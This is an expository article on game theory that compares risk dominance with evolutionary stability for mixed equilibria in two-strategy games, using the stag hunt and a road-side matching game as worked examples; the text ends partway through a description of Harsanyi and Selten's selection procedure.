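# Risk dominance and evolutionary stability as tests of mixed equilibria in two-strategy games

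## The two criteria and the games they apply to

A Nash equilibrium of a game is a choice of strategy for every player from which no player gains by switching alone. Many games have more than one, and researchers have developed two tests for comparing them. Evolutionary stability comes from biology, and risk dominance comes from economics. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone in a large population uses it, any small group that tries something else does worse than the rest. One equilibrium risk-dominates another if it is the safer choice for players who expect one of the two but do not know which.

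The smallest games to which both tests apply have two players and two strategies, A and B. Such a game can have an equilibrium in which the players use both strategies, A with probability x* and B with probability 1 − x*. Both calculations involve x*, so the two tests are easy to confuse. Evolutionary stability is a test of the mixture itself, whereas risk dominance, in the cases where Harsanyi and Selten's definition compares A with B, ranks the equilibrium in which everyone plays A against the one in which everyone plays B.

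### Where the two ideas came from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces the field's biological origins to R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why many species have about as many males as females even where most males never mate. Members of the rarer sex can expect more grandchildren, so a population with too many of one sex moves back towards equal numbers. Fisher did not put this in terms of games, and Richard Lewontin was the first to apply game theory explicitly to evolution, in 1961. John Maynard Smith introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, in 1972, and he and George Price brought it to a wide audience a year later with "The Logic of Animal Conflict".

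The economic line began with a problem about rational advice. If all players follow one theory of how to play, and all know it, the theory must recommend a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise some player would do better to ignore it. But many games have several equilibria that pass every test of being self-enforcing, as van Damme (2002) points out in *Strategic Equilibrium*, and the theory doesn't help players who cannot tell which one the others expect. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out to select a single equilibrium in every game. In *Reinhard Selten*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, Selten says that the work took about 18 years and that the pair rejected two well-developed approaches on the way. *A general theory of equilibrium selection in games* (Harsanyi and Selten, 1982), a Bielefeld working paper, covered one chapter of the theory. The finished book followed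 in 1988 and uses risk dominance as one step in a longer procedure.

Selten contributed to the development of both criteria. At Bielefeld, Peter Hammerstein, a young mathematician who advised the biologists on statistics, introduced him to evolutionary stability. Selten published "A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts" in 1980, eight years before his book with Harsanyi.

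### Payoffs, equilibria and the incentive function

A matrix of four payoffs describes a symmetric game with two strategies. Each entry is the payoff to a player who chooses the row's strategy when the opponent chooses the column's.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | a | b |
| Player plays B | c | d |

"Symmetric" means that both players face this same table, so it doesn't matter which player is first. An equilibrium is strict if each player would lose by changing strategy alone. Both players choosing A, written (A, A), is a strict equilibrium when a > c, because a player who switched to B would get c instead of a. Likewise, (B, B) is strict when d > b. The pair (A, B) is strict when b > d and c > a.

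A mixed equilibrium is never strict. A player is willing to randomise between A and B only if both give the same expected payoff, so switching to either one does not lower that payoff. Game theorists interpret a mixture either as one player choosing at random with fixed probabilities or as a large population in which a share x plays A and the rest play B. A random opponent from that population plays A with probability x, so expected payoffs are calculated the same way under both interpretations.

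Against such an opponent A earns ax + b(1 − x) on average, and B earns cx + d(1 − x). The difference between them is the incentive function:

w(x) = (a − c)x − (d − b)(1 − x)

Where w is positive, A pays more than B; where it is negative, B pays more. A mixture is in equilibrium where the two pay the same, so setting w(x) = 0 and solving for x gives

x* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

The formula gives a number for almost any four payoffs, but that number is a probability only if it lies between 0 and 1. The function w equals b − d at x = 0 and a − c at x = 1. Because w is linear, it crosses zero strictly between these points exactly when the two values have opposite signs, which can happen in two ways.

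If w is negative at 0 and positive at 1, then d > b and a > c. Each strategy is the best reply to itself, and the game is a coordination game. If w is positive at 0 and negative at 1, then b > d and c > a. Each strategy is the best reply to the other, and the game is an anti-coordination game. In the remaining cases w has the same sign at both ends and therefore everywhere between them. One strategy then pays more whatever the opponent does, and no mixture is in equilibrium. (Ties such as a = c put the crossing at an end of the line, or remove it altogether, and fall outside this classification.)

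Only the differences a − c and d − b appear in w, so adding 10 to both a and c doesn't change x*, evolutionary stability or risk dominance. But it can change which of (A, A) and (B, B) gives the higher payoff, because that depends on comparing a with d. Payoff dominance, in which one equilibrium gives every player more than another, is therefore separate from both criteria.

### Evolutionary stability

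Write u(s, m) for the payoff to strategy s against strategy m, where either may be a mixture. Maynard Smith's definition is that s is an ESS if two conditions hold for every other strategy m:

1. u(s, s) ≥ u(m, s).
2. If u(s, s) = u(m, s), then u(s, m) > u(m, m).

The conditions come in this order because the newcomers are rare. When a few m-players enter a population of s-players, almost everyone's opponents are s-players, so payoffs against s matter most. If m earns less than s against s-players, it dies out. If they earn the same, the outcome depends on the rare meetings with m-players, and s is stable only if it earns more than m in those.

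The first condition makes every ESS a Nash equilibrium. A strict equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy satisfies it with strict inequality, so A is an ESS whenever a > c, and B whenever d > b. A Nash equilibrium strategy may not be an ESS if another strategy earns the same payoff against it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a = 2 and b = c = d = 1. Everyone playing B is an equilibrium, since a lone A-player also earns 1. But two A-players who meet earn 2 each, so A can enter by chance and then spread.

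Against an opponent who plays the mixed equilibrium x*, A, B and every mixture of them earn the same payoff. The first condition therefore always holds with equality, and the second determines whether x* is an ESS. The second condition holds exactly when w slopes downward, that is, in anti-coordination games. In a coordination game, x* is an equilibrium but not an ESS.

The reason is easier to see once the population moves. The standard model of its movement is the replicator dynamics, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978. It starts from the assumption that the number of people or animals using a strategy grows, per head, at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff. The share of A then grows in proportion to the gap between A's payoff and the population average. The average is x times A's payoff plus (1 − x) times B's, so the gap comes to (1 − x)w(x), and

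dx/dt = x(1 − x)w(x)

Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, writes the same equation in a form that brings out the part of x*:

dx/dt = (a − c + d − b) x(1 − x)(x − x*)

When both strategies are present, x(1 − x) is positive, so the direction of movement depends on whether x is above or below x* and on the sign of a − c + d − b, the slope of w. In a coordination game the slope is positive and x moves away from x*. The mixed equilibrium x* therefore separates two basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which a population ends up at all-A or all-B. In an anti-coordination game the slope is negative, so x moves towards x* and every population that contains both strategies ends up there.

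With only two strategies, the static and dynamic definitions pick out the same states. Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, show that this holds for any continuous-time process in which a strategy's share rises if and only if it earns more than the alternative, not just for the replicator equation. With three or more strategies, a state can be stable under the replicator dynamics without being an ESS.

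Stability can also depend on how promptly the population responds to payoffs. Miękisz studies two models of games with a single mixed equilibrium in which the response is delayed. In one, players imitate strategies that did well in the past, and the mixture is stable if the delay is short, but the population swings around it if the delay is long. In the other, new players are the offspring of parents who played in the past, and the mixture is stable however long the delay. Below, "stable" means stable without such delays.

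### Risk dominance

Take a coordination game, in which (A, A) and (B, B) are both strict equilibria, and a player who has no idea which of them the opponent has in mind. One natural way to treat that ignorance is to suppose that the opponent plays A half the time and B half the time. Against such an opponent A earns (a + b)/2 and B earns (c + d)/2. The equilibrium (A, A) risk-dominates (B, B) when

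a + b > c + d

and (B, B) risk-dominates (A, A) when the inequality runs the other way. If the two sides are equal, neither dominates.

Harsanyi and Selten originally defined risk dominance by the losses from deviating. A player who deviates alone from (A, A) loses a − c, and one who deviates alone from (B, B) loses d − b. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses, called the Nash product. In a symmetric game both players lose the same amount, so the comparison is between (a − c)² and (d − b)². Both differences are positive in a coordination game, so (A, A) risk-dominates (B, B) when a − c > d − b, which is the inequality above rearranged. Harsanyi and Selten also derived the relation from a short list of axioms.

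Van Damme describes the same relation through x*. In a coordination game, x* is the probability of the opponent playing A at which a player is indifferent between the two strategies. It is therefore the threshold of confidence in the other player above which A is worth choosing. If x* is 0.2, for example, a one-in-four chance that the opponent plays A is enough. The equilibrium (A, A) is risk-dominant when x* is less than one half. When the players have different payoffs, each has their own threshold, and (A, A) risk-dominates when the two thresholds add up to less than 1.

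*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) still defines a symmetric coordination game by a > c and d > b, and the first equilibrium as risk dominant when a − c > d − b.

### Slope and midpoint

Both criteria, then, come from the one straight line w, but from different features of it. Stability of the mixture depends on the slope, s = (a − c) + (d − b). The risk-dominance inequality depends on the height of the line in the middle, since w(1/2) = (a + b − c − d)/2 is positive exactly when a + b > c + d. A line's slope does not fix its height at a chosen point, so neither criterion can be worked out from the other. What ties them together is the position of the crossing:

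x* = 1/2 − w(1/2)/s

When the line is above zero at the midpoint, x* is below 1/2 if the slope is positive, because the line has already crossed zero, and above 1/2 if the slope is negative, because the line has yet to cross. So when a + b > c + d, the class of game determines both which side of 1/2 the mixture is on and whether it is stable.

The part of this rule that covers coordination games is familiar. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020), for instance, includes a lemma that in a symmetric coordination game, the mixed equilibrium puts more than half its weight on the first strategy if and only if the equilibrium in the second is risk-dominant. Readers who learned the rule from coordination games can easily miss that it reverses in anti-coordination games.

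Two games can have the same mixed equilibrium, stable in one and unstable in the other. Let a = 3, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 1. Then w(x) = 3x − 1, which is zero at x* = 1/3. Exchanging the two rows of the payoff table gives a = 1, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 0, and the incentive function becomes 1 − 3x, which is also zero at 1/3. The original is a coordination game in which a + b > c + d (3 against 2). Its mixture is unstable, so a population with 35 per cent A-players moves to all A, and one with 30 per cent moves to all B. The game with exchanged rows is an anti-coordination game in which a + b < c + d (2 against 3), and both of those populations return to one third A-players.

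The exchanged game also shows why it is unsafe to use the Nash product outside coordination games. There a − c is −2 and d − b is −1, and their squares, 4 and 1, would appear to favour A, although B is the better reply to an opponent who plays each strategy half the time. The minus signs, which squaring removes, mean that a player gains by deviating from (A, A) or (B, B). Neither pair is an equilibrium, so the squares do not measure losses from leaving one.

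The table lists the four classes.

| Class of game | Payoffs | Slope of w at x* | Interior equilibrium | ESS | What a + b > c + d means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | a > c, d > b | Upward | Unstable | A and B | x* is below 1/2; (A, A) risk-dominates (B, B) |
| Anti-coordination | c > a, b > d | Downward | Stable | The mixture x* | x* is above 1/2; (A, A) and (B, B) are not equilibria |
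| A dominant | a > c, b > d | No crossing | None | A | Always true |
| B dominant | c > a, d > b | No crossing | None | B | Never true |

A game falls into one of the two upper rows when half the line's slope is larger in absolute value than its height at the midpoint. Otherwise the line is too flat, or too far from zero, to cross zero between the ends. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) sorts symmetric games in essentially this way, using a "coordination" parameter that corresponds to the slope and a "dominance" parameter that corresponds to the height at the midpoint. A mixture exists when the coordination parameter is larger in absolute value than the dominance parameter, and the sign of the coordination parameter separates coordination from anti-coordination games.

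In the coordination row, the two criteria are connected through the stability of A and B, not of the mixture. Both A and B are ESSs, and x* determines how large an invasion each can withstand. An all-A population recovers from an invasion of B-players as long as their share stays below 1 − x*, and an all-B population recovers from A-players as long as their share stays below x*. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger basin of attraction, as Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008) also note in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, so risk dominance ranks the two ESSs by how large an invasion each survives.

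In the anti-coordination row, risk dominance between equilibria cannot rank A and B. The strict equilibria are (A, B) and (B, A), and neither can dominate the other because the game is the same for both players. Some authors still use the term there. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* defines risk dominance as a relation between strategies, in which one risk-dominates another if it earns more against an opponent who plays all strategies with equal probability. This definition applies to any game, including one where neither strategy is an equilibrium when everybody plays it. The usage is harmless if the reader remembers that, in an anti-coordination game, "A risk-dominates B" means that A is the majority strategy in a stable mixture.

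The inequality a + b > c + d is worth computing for any payoff table, because Antal and colleagues prove that it is the condition for A to be the more common strategy on average in large populations where mutation turns A into B as often as B into A. Their result covers a wide range of random evolutionary processes. In anti-coordination games, one would expect this from the position of x*, since the population stays near a mixture that is more than half A when the inequality holds. The result is stronger for coordination games, because a population without mutation can settle at all A or all B, depending on where it starts.

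## The stag hunt: an unstable mixture between two stable equilibria

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin and Basis of Inequality among Men*. Several men are hunting a deer and will catch it only if each stays at his post. A hare passes within reach of one of them. Rousseau had no doubt that the man would chase it and, once he had caught it, would care very little that he had made his companions lose the deer.

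Game theorists usually reduce the party to two hunters, who choose simultaneously between hunting stag (strategy A) and hunting hare (strategy B). Van Damme explains risk dominance with the payoffs a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| You hunt hare | 3 | 2 |

A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, while one who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if the other also hunts hare. Both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are strict equilibria, because 4 > 3 and 2 > 0. Each hunter gets 4 in the first and 2 in the second, so (stag, stag) payoff-dominates (hare, hare).

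### The mixture as a dividing line

The incentive function of this game is

w(x) = (4 − 3)x − (2 − 0)(1 − x) = 3x − 2

and it is zero at x* = 2/3. When two thirds of the population hunt stag, a stag hunter expects (2/3) × 4 = 8/3 and a hare hunter expects (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 2 = 8/3.

Every strategy earns 8/3 against the mixture. That is more than the 2 that everyone gets when all hunt hare, but a population cannot stay at the mixture. Because all strategies do equally well against it, Maynard Smith's second condition decides whether it is an ESS, and it fails that condition against both pure strategies. Against a hare hunter, the mixture earns (2/3) × 0 + (1/3) × 2 = 2/3 on average, while hare hunters earn 2 against each other. Against a stag hunter, the mixture earns 11/3, while stag hunters earn 4 against each other. Either pure strategy can therefore invade.

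The replicator equation shows how fast the population leaves:

dx/dt = 3x(1 − x)(x − 2/3)

Close to the mixture, 3x(1 − x) is about 2/3, so any small gap between x and 2/3 doubles in roughly one unit of time. By contrast, a few hare hunters among stag hunters die out at a rate of 1, and a few stag hunters among hare hunters die out at a rate of 2. These rates are a − c and d − b, the losses from deviating that Harsanyi and Selten multiply to get their Nash products.

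Stag and hare are thus both ESSs, so evolutionary stability does not select between them, whereas risk dominance selects only hare. A population that starts with more than two thirds stag hunters ends up all stag, and one that starts with fewer ends up all hare.

### Three measures of risk

Against an opponent who is equally likely to play stag or hare, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 2.5, so (hare, hare) risk-dominates (stag, stag). The Nash product is also larger for (hare, hare), because a player who deviates alone loses 2 there and only 1 from (stag, stag), which gives products of 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 1 = 1.

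The indifference thresholds also show that (stag, stag) is not risk-dominant. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the opponent hunting stag at which players 1 and 2 are indifferent between stag and hare. (Stag, stag) is risk-dominant only if p₁ + p₂ < 1, but both thresholds are 2/3 here, so their sum is 4/3.

Van Damme adds a test that compares areas. In a square with player 1's probability of hunting stag along one side and player 2's along the other, each point is a pair of mixed strategies. The stability region of an equilibrium is the set of points against which its strategies are best replies for both players. For (stag, stag) this is the corner where both probabilities are above 2/3, and for (hare, hare) the corner where both are below 2/3. In the rest of the square, one player's best reply is stag and the other's is hare. The equilibrium with the larger stability region is risk-dominant.

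| | (stag, stag) | (hare, hare) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product (larger is safer) | 1 | 4 |
| Area of stability region (larger is safer) | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| Confidence the two players need, added up (smaller is safer) | 4/3 | 2/3 |

The three tests always agree, and the proof takes a few lines. Each player's threshold is the loss from deviating at (hare, hare) divided by the sum of that player's two losses. So p₁/(1 − p₁) is player 1's loss at (hare, hare) divided by the loss at (stag, stag), and likewise for player 2. Multiplying the two ratios gives

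p₁p₂ / ((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)) = Nash product of (hare, hare) / Nash product of (stag, stag)

The left-hand side is the ratio of the two areas, so the areas are always in the same ratio as the Nash products, here 4 to 1. Since (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) equals 1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂, it is larger than p₁p₂ exactly when p₁ + p₂ < 1.

Harsanyi and Selten's definition for larger games is based on the players' beliefs and gives the same answer here. Each player supposes that the opponent already knows which equilibrium is the solution, and assigns probability z to the possibility that this equilibrium is (stag, stag). An outsider who does not know z treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Since a player hunts stag only if z is above 2/3, the outsider expects each player to hunt stag with probability 1/3. If the players come to expect the same of each other, hare is the best reply for both, and because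 (hare, hare) is an equilibrium, they have no reason to change their plans.

### The four axioms

Harsanyi and Selten defended the use of a product of losses by listing four conditions that any comparison of two strict equilibria in a two-by-two game should meet, and showing that only risk dominance meets them all. Van Damme states the conditions as follows, with (A, A) and (B, B) for the two equilibria.

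1. **Completeness.** In each game exactly one of these holds: (A, A) dominates, (B, B) dominates, or neither does.
2. **Symmetry.** If the game is symmetric, and one player prefers (A, A) while the other prefers (B, B), neither dominates.
3. **Best-reply invariance.** If the players have the same best replies in two games, the same equilibrium dominates in both.
4. **Payoff monotonicity.** Suppose that (A, A) dominates or that neither does. If one player's payoff at (A, A) then rises and nothing else changes, (A, A) dominates in the new game.

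A player's best reply depends only on whether the opponent's probability of A is above or below that player's threshold. Two games therefore have the same best replies exactly when they have the same p₁ and p₂, so under best-reply invariance nothing else about the payoffs can affect risk dominance.

Together, the conditions imply that (hare, hare) dominates (stag, stag) in the stag hunt. The argument starts from a different game, in which two people want to do the same thing but disagree about which. If both choose stag, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If both choose hare, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The thresholds are 2/3 for player 1 and 1/3 for player 2, and by symmetry neither equilibrium dominates. If player 2's payoff at (hare, hare) rises from 1 to 4, then (hare, hare) dominates by payoff monotonicity. Player 2's threshold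 is now 4/(2 + 4) = 2/3, so both players have the same thresholds as in the stag hunt, and by best-reply invariance (hare, hare) dominates there too. The same steps work for any pair of thresholds. When the thresholds sum to 1, neither equilibrium dominates, and raising one player's payoff at either equilibrium makes that equilibrium dominate.

In the altered game, (stag, stag) gives the players payoffs of 1 and 2, and (hare, hare) gives them 2 and 4, so hare is the better outcome for both. In the stag hunt, stag is better for both. Best-reply invariance requires selecting the same equilibrium in both games, so anyone who thinks payoff dominance should count has to reject that axiom. The choice between risk dominance and payoff dominance depends on whether a payoff that doesn't affect anyone's best reply can be a reason to expect one equilibrium over another.

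### Players who see the payoffs with a small error

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, reach the same criterion without these axioms. They drop the assumption that the players know the payoffs exactly. In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes the result with a small error. For two players with two strategies, they prove that as the errors shrink towards zero, players who keep discarding dominated strategies are left with the risk-dominant equilibrium. (A dominated strategy is one that does worse than another whatever the opponent does.)

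The stag hunt is van Damme's worked example. Two stag hunters still get 4 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. A hare hunter gets h if the other also hunts hare and h + 1 if the other hunts stag, so h = 2 gives the game above. The value of h is uniformly distributed between −1 and 4, and each player sees it with a separate error of at most ε. Whatever the other hunter does, hare is better if h is above 3 and stag is better if h is below 0. Both equilibria exist when h is between 0 and 3.

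A player who believes the other will hunt stag with probability p expects a payoff of 4p from hunting stag and h + p from hunting hare, so stag is the better choice when 3p > h.

1. Anyone who observes a number above 3 hunts hare.
2. Take a player who observes exactly 3. The opponent's observation is as likely to be above 3 as below it, and above 3 the opponent hunts hare. So p is at most 1/2, and 3p is at most 3/2, which is far short of 3. This player hunts hare, and so does a player who observes a number slightly below 3.
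3. The boundary above which everyone hunts hare has now moved down, and the same reasoning applies to a player at the new boundary. It keeps working as long as the boundary is above 3/2.
4. At the other end, anyone who observes a number below 0 hunts stag. A player at the upper edge of the stag region gives the opponent at least an even chance of hunting stag, so 3p is at least 3/2, and this boundary moves up until it too reaches 3/2.

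Both players therefore hunt stag when they observe a value below 3/2 and hare when they observe a value above it. Risk dominance gives the same cutoff, because a + b = 4 equals c + d = 2h + 1 at h = 3/2. At h = 2 the players hunt hare, even though each is almost certain that (stag, stag) is an equilibrium with twice the payoff of (hare, hare). They do so because neither can be sure what the other believes about their beliefs, and so on through a long chain of beliefs about beliefs that ends with a player for whom hare is dominant.

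If ε is 0.01, the chain takes about 130 steps to bring the boundary down from 3 to 2, and each step adds a layer of reasoning about the other player's reasoning. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, admit that Rousseau described hunters who reasoned much less than this and did not think even about the next day.

In the same paper they show that the result depends heavily on the kind of error. The argument above needs the two observations to be correlated, as they are when both hunters estimate the number of hares in one forest. If instead each hunter has a separate small chance δ of coming across a hare so tempting that he will take it whatever the other does, a hunter who has met no such hare can expect the other to stay with the stag with probability 1 − δ. With the payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, staying is the best reply if 1 − δ is at least 2/3, so cooperation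 can survive as long as δ is at most 1/3.

Harsanyi had shown in 1973 that independent disturbances of this general kind support every equilibrium of almost any game, including the mixed ones, so they cannot select among them. Van Damme and Carlsson think the choice between the two kinds of noise has to depend on the situation. The global-games result is therefore a strong argument for risk dominance when people form separate estimates of the same facts, but a weak one when they are uncertain about each other's private circumstances. Van Damme and Carlsson also find that theories of this kind stop agreeing when there are three hunters instead of two.

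### A front between stag and hare hunters

Risk dominance also decides which strategy spreads when a population lives in space. Suppose that hunters live along a line, play against others at the same spot, and wander at random. Let x be the share of stag hunters at position y, and let D measure how fast people wander. Then

∂x/∂t = D ∂²x/∂y² + 3x(1 − x)(x − 2/3)

The last term is the replicator equation from above, applied separately at each place. If stag hunters start on the left and hare hunters on the right, a front forms where they meet. Across the front, the share of stag hunters falls smoothly from 1 to 0, and the front keeps its shape as it moves at a constant speed. The mathematician Josef Hofbauer used such travelling waves to select equilibria. His criterion selects the equilibrium that spreads through the whole space once it occupies a large enough region.

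For any coordination game the speed at which the region of A advances is

v = √(2D(a − c + d − b)) × (1/2 − x*)

In the stag hunt this is √(6D) × (−1/6), or about −0.41√D. The minus sign means the stag hunters retreat. If D is 1, hare hunting advances about 0.41 units of distance per unit of time.

The sign of the speed v does not depend on the details of the front. Multiplying the equation by the slope of the front and integrating over the whole line cancels the diffusion term and leaves v times a positive number equal to the integral of x(1 − x)w(x) from 0 to 1. Because w is linear and x(1 − x) is symmetric about 1/2, that integral is w(1/2)/6. The direction of the wave therefore depends on the sign of w(1/2), which is also the sign that the risk-dominance inequality tests. In the stag hunt w(1/2) is −1/2, so v is negative.

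Without the wandering term, a village in which everyone hunts stag would continue to do so forever, since stag is an ESS. With it, the village loses ground to neighbours who hunt hare, because the people near the border meet too many of them. Being an ESS protects stag only against a few deviants, and wandering keeps bringing more hare hunters across the border. The hare hunters need a large enough territory to begin with, since stag hunters wandering in from both sides will swamp a very small one. The two-thirds mixture occurs at only one point inside the front between the two groups, and that point moves with the front.

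### Payoff dominance in 1988 and 1995

Risk dominance selects hare, but Harsanyi and Selten's complete theory of 1988 selects stag. Their procedure takes its candidates from the smallest sets of strategies that contain all best replies to themselves. In the stag hunt these sets are stag alone and hare alone, so the mixture is not a candidate. The procedure then removes candidates that others dominate, giving payoff dominance precedence where it conflicts with risk dominance. Since (stag, stag) has a payoff of 4 and (hare, hare) has a payoff of 2, the solution is (stag, stag).

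Harsanyi and Selten knew that their 1988 solution demands a lot of the players. They discussed at length a stag hunt with payoffs of 9, 0, 8 and 7, which *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (Pulford, Colman and Lawrence, 2014) reproduces. In this game x* is 7/8, and the Nash products are 1 for stag and 49 for hare. Their solution selects stag, even though a hunter who is 85 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag should still hunt hare.

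Supporters of payoff dominance argue that two rational players would talk each other into the better equilibrium if they could, and that since both know this, they can reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this almost amounts to assuming that people reason as a group, when a theory of individual choice ought to derive such a result. They also test intuition with a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. The better equilibrium is for both to accept, but accepting is worthwhile only if you are at least 90 per cent sure the stranger will accept. They expect many people to hesitate even after a conversation.

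Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that conversation could not help in a game like the one above. A hunter who has already decided on hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if not, so he too wants the other to hunt stag and will promise to do so himself. Since a hunter makes the same promise whatever he intends, the promise carries no information. The objection depends on c being larger than d. In Miękisz's version of the game, the payoffs are 5, 0, 3 and 3. Hare is still risk-dominant there (5 + 0 < 3 + 3), but a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does, so he gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt stag.

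Harsanyi and Selten accepted Aumann's point in the postscript to their book. They concluded that talk alone might not bring players to the better equilibrium, and that theorists who consider payoff dominance essential to rationality have to build it into the definition from the start, as Harsanyi and Selten had done with an axiom.

Harsanyi later removed payoff dominance altogether, rather than ranking it below risk dominance. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, uses these measures to calculate a theoretical probability for every Nash equilibrium, and selects the most probable one as the solution. According to van Damme, the new theory differs from the 1988 theory in two ways: it compares the riskiness of all the equilibria at once instead of two at a time, and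 it does not use payoff comparisons between equilibria. Pulford and colleagues report that Harsanyi made the second change after reconsidering the stag hunt, and that he had come to believe payoff dominance gives a player no reason to choose any strategy. In the stag hunt, the least risky equilibrium is (hare, hare).

Dropping payoff dominance from a theory loses little in the games where the principle seems most obviously right. Pulford and colleagues begin with Hi-Lo, in which two players get 2 each if both choose H, 1 each if both choose L, and nothing otherwise. Almost everyone thinks H is the sensible choice. H is also risk-dominant, since the losses from deviating are 2 at (H, H) and 1 at (L, L), so a theory without payoff dominance still recommends it. The two principles disagree only when the better equilibrium is also the riskier one. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination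 Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) found that in those games neither principle reliably predicts what people do in the laboratory.

### Hunters who like or dislike risk

All the calculations so far assume that players compare average payoffs. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang ask what happens when they do not. Their players evaluate a random payoff R by the entropic risk measure

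(1/β) log E[e^(βR)]

where E stands for the average. For small β this is close to the average of R plus β/2 times its variance. A positive β therefore describes people who like risk and a negative β people who dislike it, and as β goes to zero the measure becomes the ordinary average. The players live in one population, revise their choices one at a time, and occasionally make mistakes. The authors look for the state in which the population spends almost all its time when mistakes are very rare, which for players with β = 0 is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

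The indifference point now depends on β. The paper's formula is the usual one for x* with each payoff u replaced by e^(βu). For the payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, writing r for e^β, it simplifies to

x*(β) = (r + 1) / (r³ + r + 1)

At β = 0, r is 1 and the formula gives 2/3 again. As β rises, the threshold falls, because a hunter who likes risk needs less confidence to go for the 4. As β falls, the threshold rises towards 1. The population settles on stag when the threshold is below 1/2, which requires r³ > r + 1, or β above about 0.28. At that value, a coin toss between 4 and 0 is worth about 2.53 to the hunter, the same as a coin toss between 3 and 2.

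This cutoff holds when all mistakes are equally likely. The paper also analyzes logit choice, a rule under which people make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. The condition for stag then becomes r³ > r + 2, so β has to be above about 0.42. With the same game and the same attitude to risk, a population with β between 0.28 and 0.42 would settle on stag if all mistakes were equally likely and on hare under logit choice.

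In general, risk-seeking populations choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium and risk-averse ones choose the maximin equilibrium, whose strategy has the better worst case. In the stag hunt, the worst case is 0 for stag and 2 for hare. The authors prove that when one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, the population chooses it whatever its attitude to risk. In their example, with payoffs of 4, 1, 0 and 2, strategy A has both the higher equilibrium payoff and the better worst case. They show that this result also holds for two separate populations with different payoffs, such as buyers and sellers, but the general case under logit choice remains open.

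Even with these findings, when all mistakes are equally likely, the selected equilibrium is still the risk-dominant one of a game in which each payoff u is replaced by e^(βu) if β is positive and −e^(βu) if β is negative. (The minus sign is needed because e^(βu) falls as u rises when β is negative.) If the payoffs in the table already reflect the players' attitudes to risk, this transformation is unnecessary. If they are kilos of meat or sums of money, comparing a + b with c + d can give the wrong answer for players who care about risk.

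*Playing it Safe* (2023) points out that the global-games theorem does not settle whether the selected equilibrium stays the same as players become more risk-averse, and gives a condition on payoffs under which it does. In the stag hunt above, it stays the same. Let u be any increasing function that gives less weight to each further unit of payoff, the standard way to represent risk aversion. Then u(4) + u(0) is at most u(3) + u(1), because 3 and 1 have the same average as 4 and 0 but are closer together, and u(3) + u(1) is less than u(3) + u(2). Hare therefore remains the better reply to an opponent who tosses a coin, however risk-averse the hunters are. If the payoff of 4 were 6, stag would be risk-dominant, but enough risk aversion would reverse the ranking.

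## A matching game with equal payoffs: Harsanyi and Selten choose the unstable mixture

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 procedure starts from the two strict equilibria. In the stag hunt, one of them dominates the other, so the procedure never considers the mixture. When neither dominates, the procedure replaces both with a single equilibrium, which is the mixture in a matching game with equal payoffs.

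Two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each can keep left (strategy A) or right (strategy B). If they choose the same side, they pass safely and each gets 1. Otherwise each gets 0.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| You keep left | 1 | 0 |
| You keep right | 0 | 1 |

Here a = d = 1 and b = c = 0, so w(x) = 2x − 1 and x* = 1/2. Each driver's expected payoff at the mixture is 1/2, half the payoff at either strict equilibrium. As in every coordination game, the mixture is not an ESS.

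### The procedure from start to finish

Van Damme describes Harsanyi and Selten's procedure in full, and Mitzkewitz (2017) gives a shorter user's guide in *Equilibrium Selection and Simple Signaling Games*. For a game this small, the procedure reduces to six steps.

1. Suppose that each player chooses every strategy by mistake with the same small probability. Solve that game, then let the probability shrink to zero. In the matching game, mistakes lower the stakes equally on both sides of the road and change nothing else.
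2. Split off any group of players whose best replies don't depend on anyone outside the group, and solve their game separately. The two drivers depend on each other, so there is nothing to split off.
3. Remove inferior strategies. A strategy is inferior if some other strategy is a best reply whenever it is, and in further cases too. Then merge strategies that are equivalent. Neither operation applies here.
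4. Find the smallest sets of strategies that contain all best replies to themselves, and solve each one. Left alone is such a set and so is right alone, so the first candidates are (left, left) and (right, right).
5. Compare the candidates in pairs, first by payoff dominance and then by risk dominance, and keep the least dominated. Repeat until the list stops shrinking.
6. If more than one candidate remains, take their average as a starting point, find the equilibrium that the tracing procedure reaches from there, and put it in their place.

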